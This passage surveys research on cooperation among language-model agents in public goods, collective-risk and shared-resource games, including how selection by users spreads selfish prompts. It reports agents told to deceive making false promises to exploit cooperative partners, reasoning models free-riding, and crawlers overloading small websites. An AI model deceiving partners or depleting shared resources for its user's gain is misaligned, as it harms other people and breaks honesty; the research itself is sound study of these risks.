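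Researchers first drew such diagrams for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Edward Hughes and colleagues did so in 2018 for a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), Guo, Fang and colleagues repeated the measurement with a language model, GPT-6-Luna, in a similar five-agent game. The prompt told some agents to care about the whole group and the others only about their own score. The researchers ran three episodes for each mix of the two types.

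In groups of five, an agent earned more by being self-interested if the other four were cooperative. If none of the others was cooperative, it earned more by being cooperative, because a group with no cooperative agents had hardly any apples to eat. The gain from being cooperative therefore changes from positive to negative as the number of cooperative agents rises, as in the volunteer's dilemma, which makes a stable mix of the two types possible. In a second game, where apples stop growing back if agents pick them too fast, self-interested agents earned more whatever the others did.

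The prompts set each agent's attitude but not its actions, so a self-interested agent could clean the river if it expected to gain from doing so. Each episode also had its own map and hidden rules, and there were three episodes per composition, so the diagrams are better evidence of which type earns more than of how much more it earns.

### Contributions that barely change with the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* reports payoffs for ten pairs of language models, with each pair mixed in every possible proportion within a group. The experimenters ran 3,950 games of the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group that misses its target may lose its savings. The rules were the same as in the original experiment on people, so each player had 40 units, and an equal share of the target was 20 units, or 2 per round.

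The experimenters first gave all six places to copies of one model and varied the risk from 0% to 100%:

| Model | Units given at 0% risk | Units given at 10% and 90% risk, on average | Groups that reached the target, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% |
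| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% |

Below 50% risk, a group earns most on average if nobody contributes. Yet four of the models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk, and Grok contributed far more. Strong risk aversion might justify contributing 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk and contributing helped nobody.

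This is partly because the prompt didn't state a goal. When the experimenters added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", Claude Haiku and Gemini gave almost nothing at 0% risk but still gave about 20 units at 10%. With this addition, only GPT-5.6 adjusted to the size of the risk, giving 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

Not knowing the payoffs doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour either. When asked separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 mostly identified which of two strategies would earn more at a given risk, but they contributed the same amounts as before.

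A model's behavior is therefore poor evidence of which strategy earns the most. The experimenters also grouped one model with five scripted partners that followed a fixed rule, so they could calculate the most profitable strategy. The models played that strategy in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 it happened to be contributing an equal share. With partners that never contributed, Qwen3 gave about 12 units per game after the target was out of reach. Some of this may be due to arithmetic errors, since the agents had to add up the fund themselves.

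### What one different agent earns

In each mixed group of six, one model filled between one and five places and another model filled the rest. The experimenters ran ten games for each composition at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. Payoffs here are averages over the lottery, so they don't depend on a particular group's luck.

Within a group, all agents face the same outcome, so those that contribute less always earn more, unless a missed target means certain loss. Qwen3 typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Gemini gave 2 in every round, so six Gemini agents hit the target exactly, with no surplus. With one Qwen3 agent and five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku agents gave slightly more than an equal share, and five of them with one Qwen3 agent reached the target in all 30 games.

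The effect on payoffs depends on the comparison. These are three cases at 90% risk:

| One agent | Five others | The one earns | The others earn | Its lead in the group | Earnings in a group of six like the others | Its gain from being different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Gemini | 9.52 | 9.16 | 0.36 | 20.00 | −10.48 |
| Grok | Qwen3 | 8.78 | 13.46 | −4.68 | 2.15 | 6.63 |
| GPT-5.6 | Grok | 30.60 | 5.80 | 24.80 | 2.62 | 27.98 |

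The Qwen3 agent earns slightly more than the Gemini agents in its group, but much less than a sixth Gemini agent would have earned in its place. It usually saves 2 units by withholding its last contribution, but this often makes the whole group lose its savings. Someone who looked only at the mixed groups would wrongly conclude that playing like Qwen3 increases an agent's earnings.

A Grok agent grouped with five Qwen3 agents earns less than they do because it gives more, but without it the group would almost certainly fail. These mixed groups reached the target in 25 of 30 games across the three risk levels, whereas groups of six Qwen3 agents never reached it in 60 games. A GPT-5.6 agent among Grok agents earns more than they do and would gain nothing by giving more, since they give more than enough without its help.

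GPT-5.6 earned so much partly because it contributed less when its partners were generous. It contributed 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents, compared with 19.1 when grouped with five agents of any other model. With the Grok agents, Gemini's contribution fell to 14.6 and Claude Haiku's to 16.1, mostly because they stopped contributing once the fund had reached the target. GPT-5.6 gave less from the start, and Qwen3 didn't cut its contribution at all.

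Because of these reactions, the measured gains differ from those in the basic models, which hold everyone else's choices fixed. Replacing one agent with another also changes what the remaining five do over ten rounds, and the measured gain includes the effect of that change. It is the gain from being a different type of agent, which is the relevant gain for somebody choosing an AI model. *CoopEval* (2026) gives payoffs for such a choice, in a game where each player first picks the model that will play on its behalf.

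For Gemini and Qwen3, the payoffs at 90% risk give a full set of gains. Here Gemini counts as the contributor, although Qwen3 gives only slightly less:

| Gemini agents among the five others (j) | A Gemini agent earns | A Qwen3 agent earns | Gain from being Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.15 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.18 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 3.81 | 2.17 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 3.73 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 9.16 | 2.20 | 6.96 |
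| 5 | 20.00 | 9.52 | 10.48 |

The gain is close to zero when most of the others are Qwen3 and large when most are Gemini, as expected for a good with a high threshold. The two odd values in the middle are mostly noise, caused by the one success among the ten evenly mixed groups. Each agent ends with about 2 units in a failed group and about 20 in a successful one, so a single success in ten games raises the average by about 1.8.

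Averaging these gains over random groups gives a tipping point at about 12% Gemini agents. If that one game had failed like the other nine, the tipping point would be at about 27%. So ten games per composition are enough to show that a tipping point exists, but too few to locate it precisely.

### Which model selection favours

The experimenters then calculated which of the five models would become most common if agents copied others that earned more. They used the imitation rule for finite populations with β = 1 and very rare mutation. They did this for a population of six, where everybody is in one group, and a population of 30, where agents meet in random groups of six.

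The table shows the long-run results for all five models. The tipping point and the sum of gains are calculated only from the payoffs of Gemini and Qwen3.

| Risk | Most common in a population of 6 | Most common in a population of 30 | Gemini's tipping point against Qwen3 | Sum of Gemini's six gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen3 (89%) | Qwen3 (nearly 100%) | 91% | −6.3 |
| 50% | Qwen3 (66%) | Gemini (nearly 100%) | 51% | 5.5 |
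| 90% | Qwen3 (47%) | Gemini (nearly 100%) | 12% | 17.0 |

In a population of six, selection depends only on the within-group gap, so it favours Qwen3, which gives slightly less than the agents around it. As a result, at 90% risk, the population's groups would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if all five models were equally common. Under stronger selection (β = 10), Qwen3 takes over almost completely and about 1% of games succeed.

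In a larger population, Gemini agents can gain from being grouped together. With rare mutation, the long-run result for two types depends on the sum of the gains from j = 0 to j = 5, and the sign of that sum matches the winner at all three risks. At 50% risk, Gemini wins even though it earns less than Qwen3 until it makes up about half the population. A small increase in population size is enough for this change. Gemini is already the most common model with seven agents at 90% risk and with eight at 50%, because Qwen3's lead within a group is tiny compared with how much its presence lowers the group's earnings.

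At 10% risk, no model does well. Groups of Qwen3 agents earn an average of 19.5 each, while agents that contributed nothing would earn 36. Selection can't produce that payoff because all five models contribute something.

The winners stayed the same in at least 93% of cases when the experimenters resampled their games, so the main result is probably not due to chance in the payoffs. It depends more on which models are candidates and how strong selection is. Without Qwen3 among the candidates, GPT-5.6 wins in the population of six. With weaker selection (β = 0.1), no model in that population is the most common more than about a third of the time.

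The wording of the prompt may be the study's biggest weakness. The original prompt hinted twice at an equal split. When the experimenters deleted those hints, Qwen3 gave 34.7 units instead of 18.4, and its groups reached the target. A rewording lowered Grok's contribution from 35.1 units to 20.6. All the mixed groups used the original prompt, so the selection results apply to five models under one set of instructions. With different instructions, another model could contribute the least.

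### A deceptive agent among cooperative ones

In the collective-risk games, the types were different models. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) instead created types by giving different personas to one small model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. Benevolent agents were told to care about the others' payoffs as much as their own. Deceptive agents were told to care more about their own payoffs and were allowed to mislead the others. Neutral agents received no such instructions.

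Four agents chose in each of 30 rounds between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. Harvesters split the apples, while cleaners received nothing. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners kept it level. Once waste passed 15 units, the supply of apples began to shrink. The program reversed 10% of moves at random, so agents could blame chance for bad behaviour. In half the conditions, each agent could also send a short message to the group every round.

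| Group | The one earns, with messages | Each of the three earns, with messages | The one earns, without messages | Each of the three earns, without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.72 |
| One benevolent, three deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.64 |

When agents could send messages, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 5.75 more apples per round than they did. (Tirapongprasert and colleagues give this difference as 5.43 in their text, but their table implies 5.75.) Without messages, the difference was 1.62. Messages raised the group's total from 10.18 to 11.27 apples per round, but the deceptive agent's own earnings rose by more than the total did.

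Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they then harvested. Benevolent and neutral agents almost never did this. When messages were possible, the other group members also cleaned more often, in 71% to 78% of rounds compared with 62% or 63% without messages. They couldn't stop the deceptive agent in their group from harvesting, and if they had stopped cleaning, they would have lost their own apples too.

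These gaps are between agents in the same group. Calculating what a benevolent agent would gain by becoming deceptive also requires the average payoff in a group of four benevolent agents. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran such groups but don't report that payoff, so it can only be estimated roughly. No mixed group produced more than 11.50 apples per round in total. If four benevolent agents also produce no more than that, each earns at most about 2.9 on average. A benevolent agent would then gain more than 4 apples per round by becoming deceptive when there are messages, and almost 1 when there aren't.

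Comparing the deceptive agent with a neutral one helps separate the effect of deception from that of self-interest. Without messages, a neutral agent among three benevolent ones earned 4.03, slightly more than the deceptive agent's 3.76, so the deceptive persona brought no advantage. With messages, the neutral agent earned 1.50 and the deceptive agent 7.13. Being able to make false promises therefore accounts for most of the deceptive agent's success when agents could send messages.

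The result reverses when agents can respond to a particular partner. The same researchers had pairs of agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better in any single round by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Two benevolent agents who could exchange messages earned 1.90 each per round. A deceptive agent facing a benevolent one earned 1.63, so a benevolent agent would lose 0.27 per round by becoming deceptive. Under the replicator equation, deceptive agents died out, and a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70% of the payoff tables the researchers generated by resampling their games.

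Personas make it easy to create types of agents, but they don't determine an agent's strategy. Even the group with three deceptive agents produced 10.75 apples per round with messages. One cleaner can't keep the waste down, so the deceptive agents must often have cleaned too. The experiment measured the earnings of one small model under prompts that invited deception, so it doesn't show how often agents deceive without such prompts, or whether a more capable model would keep acting on the promises.

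### Reasoning models and free-riding

Some models free-ride without being told to be selfish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Seven copies of one model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a return factor of 1.6. In every round, each agent also chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without that option.

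| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (ordinary) | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

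Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. The o1-mini agents often justified giving nothing by pointing out that it maximised their own payoff. This is correct for a single round without sanctions. If all seven agents are in one group, a contributor who gives 20 tokens gets back only 4.6 and loses 15.4. But every agent in the group was a copy of the same model, and each ended up with about 40 tokens per round, as if nobody had contributed.

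The experiment therefore shows how these models behave and how much a group made up of one model earns. It doesn't show how much a reasoning model would earn in a group of contributors, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't mix models. The evidence that reasoning causes free-riding is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. At medium effort, o3-mini never gave 5 tokens or fewer. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and the models differ in other ways besides whether they reason.

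*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by testing the same models at successive stages of training. Copies of each model, drawn from seven families of small models, played one another for 200 rounds. In the public goods game, when the models could see the last 40 rounds, the original models contributed 57% to 60% of the time on average, depending on the return. After training on examples of good answers, they contributed 34% to 43% of the time. Further training on preferences or rewards lowered this slightly, to between 31% and 42%. Much of the decline therefore came from ordinary training to follow instructions. Contributions also became more sensitive to the return after training.

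Other models behave differently. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that contributions by Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's contributions fell. As Teo reports, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and found that cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48. Results for one model therefore don't reliably predict how another will behave.

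Guo and colleagues tested newer models in the river-cleaning game, giving teams of five copies of the same model five attempts at the same map. In teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, agents cleaned less in later attempts and earned less as a result. One agent wrote in its notes that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept cleaning. This difference doesn't match which models used reasoning, because DeepSeek had it switched off, while Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 had it on.

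Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one group, again with only three episodes. Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 almost stopped. Opus 5.5 earned far less than it did among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most from the mixture. Opus 5.5 may still have earned more than it would have by stopping, since in the diagram for GPT-6-Luna, a lone cooperative agent earned more than it would have by joining the free-riders. Testing this would require groups with the same four partners and a fifth agent that doesn't clean.

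## Selection among AI agents when users copy what pays

Suppose thousands of AI assistants use the same online service, which slows down for everyone when it receives too many requests. Each assistant can either hold back or send requests as fast as possible for its own user. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain that users can only pick a model and give it broad instructions, because the assistants act too quickly for users to approve each decision. If users whose assistants don't hold back get faster service and other users copy their settings, free-riding spreads, even though the assistants neither reproduce nor imitate.

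### What people could copy

People can copy the agents that earn more in at least three ways:

| Who copies | What they copy | Payoff they compare | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A model and the instruction they give it | How well the assistant serves them | Other users' results |
| Operators, who run agents as a business | A system prompt (an agent's standing instructions), often with changes | Profit, or a score on a task | Other prompts in use |
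| Developers | Behaviour that scored well in training | A reward, such as people's approval | The model's other attempts |

The last column matters because users who compare themselves with random others in a large population respond to G(x), while an operator who compares only agents sharing one resource responds to the within-group gap. This difference explains why the winning model in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* changed with population size.

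A developer could also score whole teams and copy from the best one. *When groups attract* (2026), a theoretical study of public goods games, found that copying from groups with high average payoffs favours contributors, because those groups tend to contain more of them. Copying individuals with high payoffs favours free-riders. Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast with language models in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* reports that their prompts shifted to defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

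Some of this copying already happens. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, two tools that use evolutionary algorithms to search for prompts that perform well on a task. Developers also train models on results, which can change behaviour that nobody meant to reward. In an experiment by El and Zou (2025) that Pilgrim and colleagues cite, models trained to compete for an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully.

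The evidence that free-riding spreads when users copy one another comes from models. Willis and colleagues describe a real case of AI systems damaging a shared resource, in which programs collecting training data overloaded small code-hosting websites and took some down. That is a collective action problem, but it doesn't show that aggressive programs became more common because they did better than restrained ones.

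Selection also requires copies to behave like the original, but a copied instruction may not reliably produce the same behaviour. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, told agents either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" and had pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with penalties. Multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged. Yet when no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish instruction, while at larger scales Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative one. A user who copies a successful instruction could therefore get different behaviour on a task that measures payoffs in other units.

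### A population of 512 users

Willis and colleagues studied the first kind of copying, by users. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Half the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. The programs play without further calls to the model, which makes games with hundreds of agents practical.

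Each game lasts 20 rounds, and agents see only how many of the others contributed in earlier rounds, not who did:

- In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 and the group shares 2 equally.
- In the collective-risk game, a contributor gives up 1, and every member receives 2 if at least half the group contributes in that round.
- In the shared-resource game, a free-rider harvests twice as much as a contributor, and what remains of the stock then regrows. If everyone holds back, a full stock stays full. If nobody does, it is gone after one round.

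Most programs react to what the others do, so a program's attitude, Collective or Selfish, does not fully determine whether it contributes. The researchers ran every program against all possible histories of a seven-round game with four players. Collective programs contributed 33% to 91% of the time and Selfish programs 8% to 28%, depending on the model and the game. In the public goods game, the gap between the two was largest for Claude (68% and 8%) and smallest for Gemini (39% and 14%).

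The next step was to mix Collective and Selfish programs from one model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Willis and colleagues measured each group's total payoff as welfare efficiency, which is 0% for the lowest total the rules allow and 100% for the highest. The results depended on the share of Collective programs:

| Game | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collapses at around 40% Collective | Good even with no Collective programs | Collapses at around 40%, to almost zero when most are Selfish |
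| Collective risk | High from about 40% Collective | High from about 50% | High from about 45% |
| Shared resource | High when all are Collective; worse in larger groups when most are Selfish | Good at any share in groups of 4; at most 50% in groups of 64 | Like Claude |

In the collective-risk game, efficiency peaks when about half the programs are Collective. Above that share, more agents contribute than the threshold requires, and the extra contributions help nobody.

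These curves show how much a group loses as Selfish programs become more common. They don't show whether Selfish programs will spread, because a group's total doesn't show which attitude earns more at a given share. The researchers therefore simulated 512 users who could copy one another. In each generation, every user's assistant played four games in random groups, with either 4 or 64 members in every group. Each user then picked another user at random and copied that user's model and attitude with a probability given by the imitation rule for finite populations, with β = 1. The researchers rescaled payoffs to between 0 and 1, so even the largest possible difference raises the probability of copying only from 50% to 73%. A user who switched received a new program from the set for that model and attitude, since people can tell each other which model and instruction they use but rarely know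 the strategy behind it. Occasional mutations changed a user's model or attitude at random.

After 2,000 generations, the averages over 100 runs were:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

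In groups of 64, GPT with a Selfish instruction became the most common choice in the public goods game (65% of users) and the collective-risk game (80%). GPT's Selfish programs also did the most damage to public goods when they were in the majority. In the shared-resource game, 67% of users chose a Selfish instruction with either Claude or GPT.

The 23% efficiency in the collective-risk game is not a better result than the 4% in the public goods game. It is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody contributed. Such a group avoids the worst outcome in the collective-risk game, which is to miss the threshold by one contributor and waste all the contributions.

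### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably kept the Collective attitude common in groups of four. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective agents, and if those groups do much better than others, users will copy their members. When 40% of users are Collective, a Collective agent in a group of four has a 6.4% chance that the other three members are all Collective. In a group of 64, the chance that the other 63 are all Collective is about 1 in 10²⁵.

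But larger groups would weaken the incentive to contribute even if group composition had no effect. In the public goods game, each member of a group of n receives 2/n for every unit contributed. An agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four, a net loss of 0.5 per round, but only 0.03 in a group of 64, a net loss of 0.97.

The other two games have the same problem. In a single round of the collective-risk game, contributing raises an agent's expected payoff only if its chance of being pivotal is above one half. That chance is never more than 44% in a group of four, so contributing lowers its expected payoff by at least 0.11. In a group of 64, the chance is at most 10%, and the loss is at least 0.80. In the shared-resource game, if the stock is full and one agent takes the larger harvest while everyone else takes the smaller one, the next round's stock is 16% below full in a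 group of four but only 0.8% below in a group of 64.

Chance differences between groups can't alone explain the result. The public goods game is linear and its return factor of 2 is below the group size, so in random groups agents that always contribute still earn less on average than agents that never do. Playing more games per generation also averages out a user's luck in who they are grouped with, so if luck mattered much, more games should lower the Collective share. Raising the number of games from 4 to 16 left the share in groups of four at 40% in the public goods game and lowered it only from 56% to 54% in the shared-resource game.

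Group composition can still matter if agents respond to one another. Gemini's Collective programs for the public goods game most resemble a strict rule of contributing in the first round and then only if all the others contributed in the round before. Suppose every Collective agent follows this rule and every Selfish agent always free-rides. In a group of four, a Collective agent with three Collective companions earns 40 over the 20 rounds, while a free-rider in its place would earn 21.5. In any other group, it loses 0.5 in the first round and then stops contributing. The average gain from being Collective is therefore

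G(x) = −0.5 + 19x³,

where x is the share of Collective agents. The tipping point is at 30%. In groups of 64, the same rule gives −0.97 + 19x⁶³, and the tipping point rises to 95%. Most of this increase comes from the scarcity of fully Collective groups. If the group's return factor rose to 32, so that each contribution still returned 0.5 to the agent that made it, the tipping point would only fall to 89%. For strict programs, then, the explanation that Willis and colleagues give looks right.

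Claude's and GPT's Collective programs are closer to a lenient rule of contributing if at least one other agent did. In a group of four, an agent with this rule earns less than a free-rider would in its place, whatever the mix of agents, because the others go on contributing after one member stops. If the other three follow the lenient rule, an agent earns 10 more over the 20 rounds by free-riding.

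Results for different strengths of selection also count against a lasting advantage for Collective users. These are the averages for groups of four:

| Strength of selection (β) | Collective users, public goods | Efficiency | Collective users, shared resource | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 71% | 61% | 83% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 56% | 91% |
| 4 | 18% | 49% | 12% | 94% |

Without selection, random copying and mutation would give Collective users an average share of 50%. Stronger selection would raise their share above 50% if they reliably earned more, but in the public goods game it lowered their share. The 40% in the main result is therefore probably due partly to weak selection as well as to group composition. In the shared-resource game, Collective users had an advantage under weak selection, when all six combinations of model and attitude were still common. Under strong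 selection, Gemini with a Selfish instruction rose to 87% of users.

Efficiency nevertheless rose to 94%, because Gemini's Selfish programs do well together in small groups. The share of users who choose a Selfish instruction therefore poorly predicts how much damage they do. A better test of the group-selection explanation would record the payoff to each attitude in every possible mix of attitudes within a group, and raise the return factor along with group size so that each contributor's return on their own contribution stays the same.

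In a pair, an agent can respond directly to its only partner. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated selection among agents playing a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma, using four newer models. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 GPT-4o agents on networks and let their prompts replicate and mutate for 100 generations. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma persisted, though its stability depended heavily on network structure. Both results are consistent with the collapse in groups of 64, where withholding a contribution punishes everyone and one agent's choice hardly changes the number of contributors that the others see.

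### Copying prompts in a simulated market

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, an early experiment on selection among language models, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had pairs of agents play a donor game, in which one agent can give up resources to benefit the other. After each of ten generations, the top-earning half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, didn't reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents, and decreased among GPT-4o agents.

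Pilgrim and colleagues point out that cooperation could rise in this design without selection. A model that writes a new strategy from old advice may change that advice in a particular direction, whether or not it came from the highest earners. Their own experiment therefore includes a control in which agents are copied at random.

In one experiment, 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts. In two markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged 1 unit for every token of output (a token is a word or part of a word) and didn't penalise mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most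 profitable agents. In the control, which had no payments, two random agents left in each round, and new agents with rewritten copies of other random agents' prompts replaced them.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
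| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

To break even, an agent needs to get 80% of answers right in the market with fines and use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the market with charges. Prompts that survived the fines told agents to work "step by step" and check their calculations, while those that survived the charges included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of ten runs with charges, all 20 agents ended with prompts descended from a single original.

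The agents couldn't have planned this, because they weren't given the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rules either. Accuracy collapsed in the second market because the charge for written working favored agents that wrote out less of it, and those agents also make more mistakes.

In the control, which had no selection, accuracy still rose to 67%. With only ten runs, that increase wasn't statistically significant, but rewriting may well favour longer and more careful prompts, so some of the rise to 94% could come from rewriting rather than selection. Final accuracy was significantly higher than in the control, but token use in the market with fines was not. The fall to 10% is the clearest effect of selection, because the control moved in the opposite direction.

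In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, an agent's income depends on its own answers and not on what the other 19 agents do, so no agent can free-ride and the market isn't a collective action problem. The experiment does provide evidence that copying profitable prompts can quickly change a population's behaviour, including behaviour that the market doesn't price. If restraint in using a shared resource took extra tokens, a charge on tokens might select against it in the same way, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

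### How closely real users resemble the model

Real users don't choose assistants only by comparing results. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and any other preference unrelated to payoffs. They present it as a way to find where imitation would lead, not how long it would take or what will happen in a particular market. A generation in the simulation has no fixed length, and even users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time.

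Habit weakens the response to payoffs, much as a lower β does. With β at 0.25, users in groups of 64 reached an efficiency of 19% in the public goods game, 26% in the collective-risk game and 24% in the shared-resource game. The Collective share was higher than before, at 23% to 36%, but outcomes were still poor. If habit only makes users less sensitive to payoffs, it weakens the result but doesn't reverse it.

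Prices, by contrast, can favour one type over the other. In the public goods game, a charge of more than 0.97 for each round of free-riding would make contributing the better choice in groups of 64, and a charge of more than 0.5 would be enough in groups of four. An online service can impose such a charge by billing for each request, and it can also limit how many requests an assistant sends. Willis and colleagues similarly recommend reputations, communication and limits on what agents can do. Their simulation models imitation without these protections, so it is most relevant to resources that nobody meters or manages.

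Users may also find it hard to tell who earns more. The simulation gives them an accurate payoff for the person they might copy. In practice, an assistant may seem to work well because its user has an easier task or a better internet connection, and random errors like this would weaken selection further.

A more serious objection to treating AI agents as an evolving population is that developers can update a model and change the behaviour of every assistant that runs on it at once. In the simulation, new types usually appear one user at a time. Under the strict rule in groups of four, where the tipping point is 30%, one update to a model with 40% of users could carry a population of free-riders past the tipping point. It couldn't in groups of 64, where the tipping point is 95%. An update could equally turn contributors into free-riders.

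Pilgrim and colleagues cite a dispute over how far such control goes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warned that AI capable of evolving could cause a major transition in evolution. Maarten Boudry replied in *Domesticated, not feral* (2026) that such AI is "not yet a Darwinian threat", and Müller and colleagues answered that the danger is too grave to leave to intuition. The comparison with domestic animals is useful, but breeding is also selection, and its results depend on what breeders reward. If users judge an assistant only by what it does for them, developers who keep the versions users like best will favour free-riding.

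Developers could instead train models to favour outcomes that are good for the group, or put that goal in the default system prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest testing whether either step changes the outcome of imitation. Users who can replace the default with a Selfish instruction, or switch to a rival's model, would still have the same reason to do so. The effect of either step would therefore depend partly on how many users keep the default after seeing what others earn without it.

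## Copies of one AI model that choose alike

In a stable mix of contributors and free-riders, either some agents always contribute and the others never do, or every agent contributes with the same probability. The second case requires each agent to make its own random draw. The formula for G(x) also assumes that each group member contributes with probability x, whatever the others do. Copies of one AI model may violate that assumption because they respond in the same way and often receive the same input.

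In a volunteer's dilemma with 20 agents, where the cost of volunteering (c) is a quarter of the benefit (b), each agent volunteers with probability 0.07 at the stable mix. If the agents draw separately, nobody volunteers 23% of the time. If all 20 share one draw, either everyone volunteers or nobody does, and nobody does 93% of the time. With b = 4 and c = 1, the shared draw lowers average earnings from 3 to 0.21. The average rate of volunteering is 7% in both cases, so that rate alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

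Choosing alike does less harm if the good needs more contributors. The piano in the earlier example needs three of five housemates, and 71% of people contribute at the stable mix. Groups then succeed 86% of the time if members choose independently and 71% if a single random draw decides for all of them. If the piano needed all five and each housemate helped with probability 0.9, a shared draw would raise the success rate from 59% to 90%.

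### Copies that read the same input

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini et al., 2026) compared people with 16 language models on open-ended questions, such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When different answers earned the reward, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick an obscure answer, but then picked the same one. Pairing different models or increasing the randomness of their output reduced agreement, but the models still agreed more often than people did.

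Games with payoffs show a similar split. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. They scored each result against a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A score of 0 matches the equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games. Several smaller models did well in games that reward matching choices but scored below −0.5 in games where the players had to choose differently.

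The same researchers tested 11 smaller models in a game for four to six agents. The game resembles the volunteer's dilemma because the highest effort by any one agent can benefit everyone, but effort lowers the payoff of the agent who makes it. When agents had two actions to choose from, ten of the models did worse than the equilibrium and one matched it.

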